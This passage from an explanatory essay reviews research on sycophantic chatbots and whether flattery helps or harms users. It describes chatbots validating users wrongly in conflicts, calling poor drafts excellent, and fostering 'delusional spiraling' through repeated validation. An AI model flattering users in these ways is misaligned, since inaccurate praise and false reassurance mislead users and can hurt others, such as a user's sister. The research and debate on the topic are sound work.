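Even clear results would leave several explanations untested. The experiment takes place in one sitting, so it can't show whether people would choose differently for next week. The answers follow ten prewritten templates, which are unlikely to make anyone feel deeply understood. And a person may be happy to hear that she got a maths question wrong but still hate to hear that she treated her sister badly.

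### Is the user better off?

A mildly sycophantic chatbot could be bad for people even if research showed that they want it, know what it is, and would choose it again next week. Critics point mainly to its effects on personal relationships. Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more certain that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility or repair the damage. It also made them more willing to use the chatbot again, so people preferred the version that did more harm.

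Part of that result may come from the comparison chatbot, which told people they had behaved badly and may have made them unusually willing to apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that comparing two chatbots doesn't show how either affects people relative to using no AI. Their own experiment included people who had no chat, and its results are more encouraging. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it favoured the answers they were already inclined to give. It also made people more confident in their decisions.

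So a sycophantic adviser can be better than none, but that doesn't show that the sycophancy is useful. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Such a chatbot might have helped people more, since extra sycophancy reduced the amount of useful information in the replies.

Harm could also build up slowly, and most of these conversations lasted only minutes. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with an AI model. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how repeated validation can mislead even a perfectly rational user, though we can't learn from a theoretical model how often this happens to real people.

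Sinan Aral's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the case against sycophancy is incomplete. According to LaMontagne, the researchers suggest that verbal sycophancy, meaning praise and reassurance, might help people who lack confidence. A new employee who ignores good advice because she doubts herself might use more of it if it came with encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a chatbot more without the encouragement. Raphaël Raux, one of the researchers, compares this to advice from friends, which people sometimes take better when it is kind and sometimes need to hear bluntly.

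The group is still running its experiment, and the evidence so far gives its idea little support. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that validation makes people more receptive to criticism and found none. Opposing arguments and facts had no more influence in conversations where the chatbot also gave more support. But the conversations they compared differed in many ways, and they looked at the average participant, not at people who lack confidence.

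Naveed and Fain found that people's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the default. That loss helps someone who is too sure of a weak argument, but it may harm someone who already doubts all her opinions. In the email study, people added about 15 words to their drafts after franker feedback from the objective chatbot, compared with 9 for the default. At least on this easy task, the extra work did not clearly improve their emails.

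The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot judged what had happened by telling people they were in the right, while the MIT group mainly defends encouragement. A chatbot could satisfy both by saying, "This was a hard letter to write, and the second paragraph will hurt her." It is harder to satisfy both when the encouragement is itself a false judgment, as when a chatbot calls a poor draft excellent to keep a nervous writer going. The praise may help her finish, but it may also lead her to send a poor draft to a publisher.

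Flattery also affects people other than the user. If a chatbot persuades Marta that she owes her sister no apology, that hurts her sister too. Neither Marta's survey answers nor her choices measure this harm, however carefully researchers record them. Economists usually treat harm to others as a reason to limit a product, even when its customers are fully informed and satisfied.

Beshears and colleagues suggest that an institution should steer people only when the different measures of their interests mostly agree, and should let them opt out. The measures largely agree on checkable facts, because people say they want the truth, raters usually prefer an answer that corrects a common misconception to one that repeats it, and experts favour accuracy. A developer could therefore make its chatbot candid about facts by default without overriding many users' wishes.

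The measures disagree on comfort and praise, so the case for asking the user is stronger there. Some companies have required new employees to say whether they wanted to join the savings plan, with no default. The share who joined was between the shares under opt-in and automatic enrolment, but closer to the latter. A chatbot could also require a choice before the first conversation, by showing the user a frank reply and a gentle reply to the same piece of work and asking which kind they want from now on. If the firm described the two replies fairly, it would learn what people choose when they understand the options.
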